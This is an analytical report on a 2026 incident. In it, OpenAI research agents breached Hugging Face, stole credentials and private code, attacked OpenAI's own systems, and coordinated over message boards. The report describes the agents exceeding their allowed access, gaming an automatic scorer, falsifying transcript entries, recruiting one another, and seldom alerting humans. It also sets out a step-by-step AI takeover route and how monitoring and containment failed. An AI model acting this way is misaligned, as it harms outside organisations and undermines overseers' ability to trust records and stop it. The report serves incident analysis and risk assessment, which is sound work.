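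Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It lists five customer datasets that the agents opened, all apparently connected with the test. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, used somebody's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and attacked OpenAI's own research systems. None of these accounts mentions anyone being hurt.

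Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through monitoring that uses AI to sort security alerts, and shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. When it announced the attack three days later, it didn't know whose agents they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's systems, and the company linked it to the attack the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the link when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

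### What is still unknown

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July. This outside investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. They checked samples by hand and found errors, and they say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

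Accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack similarly. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer, 89 had expressed interest in solutions or other agents' work, and about 60 were motivated mainly by the scorer. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

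Nobody outside OpenAI knows how typical the incident was. California sued the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of them public. The figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegation. The complaint also mentions incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and RubyGems, a library of shared code.

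### What people concluded

Cotra went further in a personal essay than in the report she co-wrote. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening a file of answers. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked on shared projects that continued after individual agents had stopped running.

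Her route to a takeover goes through an AI company:

1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside the company and keep it running.
2. They bring newer and more capable models into the group, and tamper with the company's security and monitoring.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to these systems, until the group controls the company and the development of future AI.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems, and the group can then seize power.

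Her six-month forecast is about the first step, as she explained on 30 August, though some readers took her to be predicting a takeover within months. She expects that the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up such a hidden operation within those six months. She also fears that the incident was the last clear warning, because a later group could hide its actions better.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But the company expects attackers to build groups of agents like this on purpose, and it concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

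The Bloomberg editorial that urged readers not to panic attributed the 2026 incidents to weak oversight and engineering flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan largely agreed in September, but said that companies must now invest in controlling their agents. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the computer-crime statute when the Morris worm had also been an experiment that escaped.

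Most of these readings are compatible. OpenAI could have been careless, the agents could have meant no damage, and the same behaviour could still be dangerous in a more capable system. The main disagreement is about the later steps.

### How large the harm was

The incident affected a handful of organisations, and its effects were minor for nearly all their users. It is local and endurable on Bostrom's grid. In Apollo Research's terms it is almost certainly a deviation, although neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's first disclosure includes a figure for the cost.

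Persistence is harder to judge. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, but similar behaviour had been going on at OpenAI since May. OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what had happened, though not all at once. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. The harm was fairly easy to interrupt once people noticed it, but they took much longer to notice than they should have.

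### Which links people observed and which they assumed

Cotra's route can be compared with the evidence step by step:

| Step | Evidence from July |
|---|---|
| Agents cooperate in ways their developer did not intend | Observed on a large scale |
| A group of agents keeps itself running in secret | Not observed, though another model later reused material that the first agents had left behind |
| Agents tamper with monitoring | Partly observed, since they altered some records to test ways of fooling the scorer |
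| Stronger models join, and the company hands over its work | Not observed |
| The group seizes power and people can't take it back | Not observed |

The third row matters most for the near future, and the two reports are hard to reconcile on it. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the agents' records, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use logs other than these transcripts. The false entries were small and obvious tests, but a person checking the agents' work from those transcripts would have been reading a partly false record.

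Even if Cotra is right that the agents had gone more than half of the way, the chance of going the rest of the way depends on how likely each remaining step is. Suppose that three steps remain. If each has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of reaching the end is 73 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, it is one in a million. We can't work out which is closer to the truth from the distance already covered alone.

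"Halfway" also depends on the scale, and on a logarithmic one like Apollo's even fairly modest damage can look close to extinction.

Cotra was describing how the agents' motives and teamwork had changed, and she called it a feeling, so it would be unfair to read her as giving a 50 per cent chance of takeover. Her comparison with six months earlier is useful evidence about the direction of change, but much weaker evidence about the last two rows of the table, because nothing in July tested whether a company would hand over control or people could take it back.

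### What one event adds to the record

The incident shows that agents can organise a large attack that nobody asked for. How much this should change someone's overall estimate depends on their earlier beliefs. Someone who had given this link a 5 per cent chance should multiply their estimate for the whole chain by 20, if the other links stay the same, while someone who had given it 95 per cent should hardly change theirs. This explains some of the difference in reactions, because people who expected such an attack could take it calmly without thinking AI any safer than Cotra does.

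The actions of the 700 attackers are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones, because nearly all the attackers ran on one model, most had the same kind of problem, and they read the same messages. We can't estimate from one event how often such attacks will happen or how the sizes of future ones will be distributed.

The incident provides one measured conditional probability. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. If OpenAI put the same model in the same situation again, it should expect a similar result. The figure is only weak evidence about other models. About 5 per cent of the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol agents, but that share means little unless we know how many agents of each kind had the chance to join.

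Related incidents make it less likely that the July incident was a freak event. In May, during unrelated research, OpenAI agents used access keys that other people had left exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. California alleges that on 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. Similar failures at two companies suggest a shared cause, such as training methods that reward finishing a task by any means.

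### Which barriers failed, which held, and why

OpenAI's first line of defence, isolation, failed more than once. The second, human review, failed even though people had the relevant information. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using a shared service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July other staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of that service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings.

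This supports the sceptics' view that better precautions would have prevented the attack. But the fact that a known security flaw was behind this incident doesn't mean later ones will be containable. OpenAI repaired the flaw it found in early July, and less than two days after the repaired service came online, agents had reached the internet by another route that nobody had known about. Every break-in has some flaw behind it, which usually looks easy to fix afterwards. Containing future incidents depends on people finding flaws faster than agents do, which they failed to do in July.

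A third barrier, the agents' own restraint, was weak. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the other agents whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea after one objected. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

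Hugging Face's monitoring worked as designed, but slowly. The main attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

The attack shrank before Hugging Face had shut out any of the agents, apparently by luck. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them unexpectedly, but nobody has explained what it was. The remaining agents could still download Hugging Face's source code almost a day later.

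Luck may have helped inside OpenAI too. Agents planted an altered program where other test runs could have loaded it, and OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

The incident did not test an important barrier, people's ability to stop agents that try to evade them. The agents focused on fooling an automatic scorer and seldom wrote about hiding from people. OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually stopped them, but the agents had made little effort to avoid being stopped, so this success is poor evidence about agents that try to.

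### Whether the failure spread

The failure spread quickly between agents. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and within six hours 76 had. On 11 July one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. After other agents confirmed the discovery and posted it, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent within the day.

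A single reproduction number would be misleading because there were two mechanisms. The first was a common cause, since the same kind of impossible task led agents to look in the same place, where they found the board. The second was closer to contagion, since agents then recruited one another, handed out assignments and shared tools. Removing the impossible tasks would reduce the first, but the second could start again wherever agents could leave messages for each other.

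The number of agents that OpenAI launched limited the spread. New participants appeared as the company started more agents on 10 and 11 July, and they all depended on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's report describes no agent that moved the model itself to an outside machine. Without such a move, the spread could last only as long as OpenAI kept the agents running.

Wiping the message board was less effective than it looks. OpenAI erased an earlier board when it rebuilt the service on 6 July, and agents set up new ones within three days. Some of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use, so the model may have kept the habit of using a board even after the notes were gone. The first failure also made a later one easier, even though the first agents had stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that the earlier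 attackers had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

The failure spread much less between organisations. The more serious possibility was a common-cause failure, because a great many developers use models and software from Hugging Face and a tampered file could have reached all of them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and that its checks found its published software clean. The agents changed one private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but it never reached Hugging Face's products.

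### Whether anything was irreversible

Most of the damage was easy to repair. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen keys. The incident did not destroy the means of repair, although the company's first attempt to analyse the attack failed. It tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

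The loss of secrecy can't be reversed. Agents copied private data and source code and put some of the data in public repositories. If an outsider copied that data, nobody can get it back. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report from November, quotes Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf as saying the agents stole no critical data. That seems generous if his claim covers the production database keys that OpenAI lists among the stolen items, but replacing a key makes the stolen copy useless.

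The incident did some permanent damage, about as much as the loss of the temple photographs in Bengaluru. It provides almost no evidence about whether people could recover from a catastrophe, because nobody lost anything that recovery depends on.

### What would have to change in a stronger system

Whether we can infer a worse incident from this one depends partly on whether the cause was a habit or a lack of skill. The evidence points to a habit. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had both increased as training went on. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur. A more capable model would probably learn the same habit from the same training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a company could produce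 the same behaviour in an ordinary-sized model by training it to persist.

But developers may be able to train away a habit that comes from training. OpenAI now plans to penalise this kind of behaviour during training. It also reports that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems in this test when they ran with the instructions and tools of its public products. If that result holds up, it is good news about ordinary use. However, it comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, soon after the company's precautions had failed, and the outside investigation did not cover it.

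For the outcome to be permanent and worldwide, a stronger system would need more than greater skill at hacking:

- It would have to hide from people and not just from a scorer. Cotra thinks that the July agents could easily have done this if they had been trying to. Nobody has tested that.
- It would have to keep running after its developer decided to stop it, either unnoticed inside the company or on computers elsewhere.
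- It would need an aim that lasts longer than a test. The July agents wanted a passing score, and several sacrificed their own chance of one to help the group, but none is known to have wanted anything beyond the test.
- It would need control over things that people can't do without, such as power grids or weapons, or over the development of its successors.

Some of these changes could happen together. An agent that plans better may also see reasons to hide, and a company that trusts its agents with more work also gives them more access. Other changes depend on how much control companies and governments choose to give up.

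The July agents also made many mistakes. They misread how the test worked, announced nonexistent patterns in computer restarts, and accidentally impersonated one another. But they corrected each other, passed on notes, and invented digital signatures to deal with the impersonation, so working as a group made up for some of their individual unreliability. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more erratic over long tasks, which might suggest that such groups will keep undermining their own work, but this is less reassuring than it would be for a single agent.

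### What would change a fair judge's mind

Safely repeating the July test in a closed replica would provide some of the most useful evidence. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents ask whether the agent would have been willing to do something more severe under different circumstances. If agents in the replica refused to cause lasting damage even when it would have helped them pass, that would count against Cotra's route. If they caused such damage, and especially if they hid it from people, that should considerably raise the probability we assign to the early links.

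It would also be worrying if an AI company found agents that had survived a deliberate attempt to shut them down, or that were paying for their own computers. Either would be the first direct evidence for a step in the argument that is still an assumption. Another attack as large as July's, at a company that had taken all the recommended precautions, would undermine the explanation that carelessness caused the July attack.

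We should be reassured if stronger models, given the same impossible tasks, reported that the tasks were impossible and stopped. We should also be reassured if automatic systems repeatedly caught and ended attempted escapes within minutes, provided that outsiders could check the record. How the 80 alleged cases were found matters too. If alarms exposed most of them early, monitoring works better than the July incident suggests, but there are probably other undiscovered cases if staff came across most of them by chance.

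The episode of 20 September is an early test, and the result is mixed. OpenAI had said in August that its staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. According to the complaint, its systems detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting problems but was still slow to stop them.
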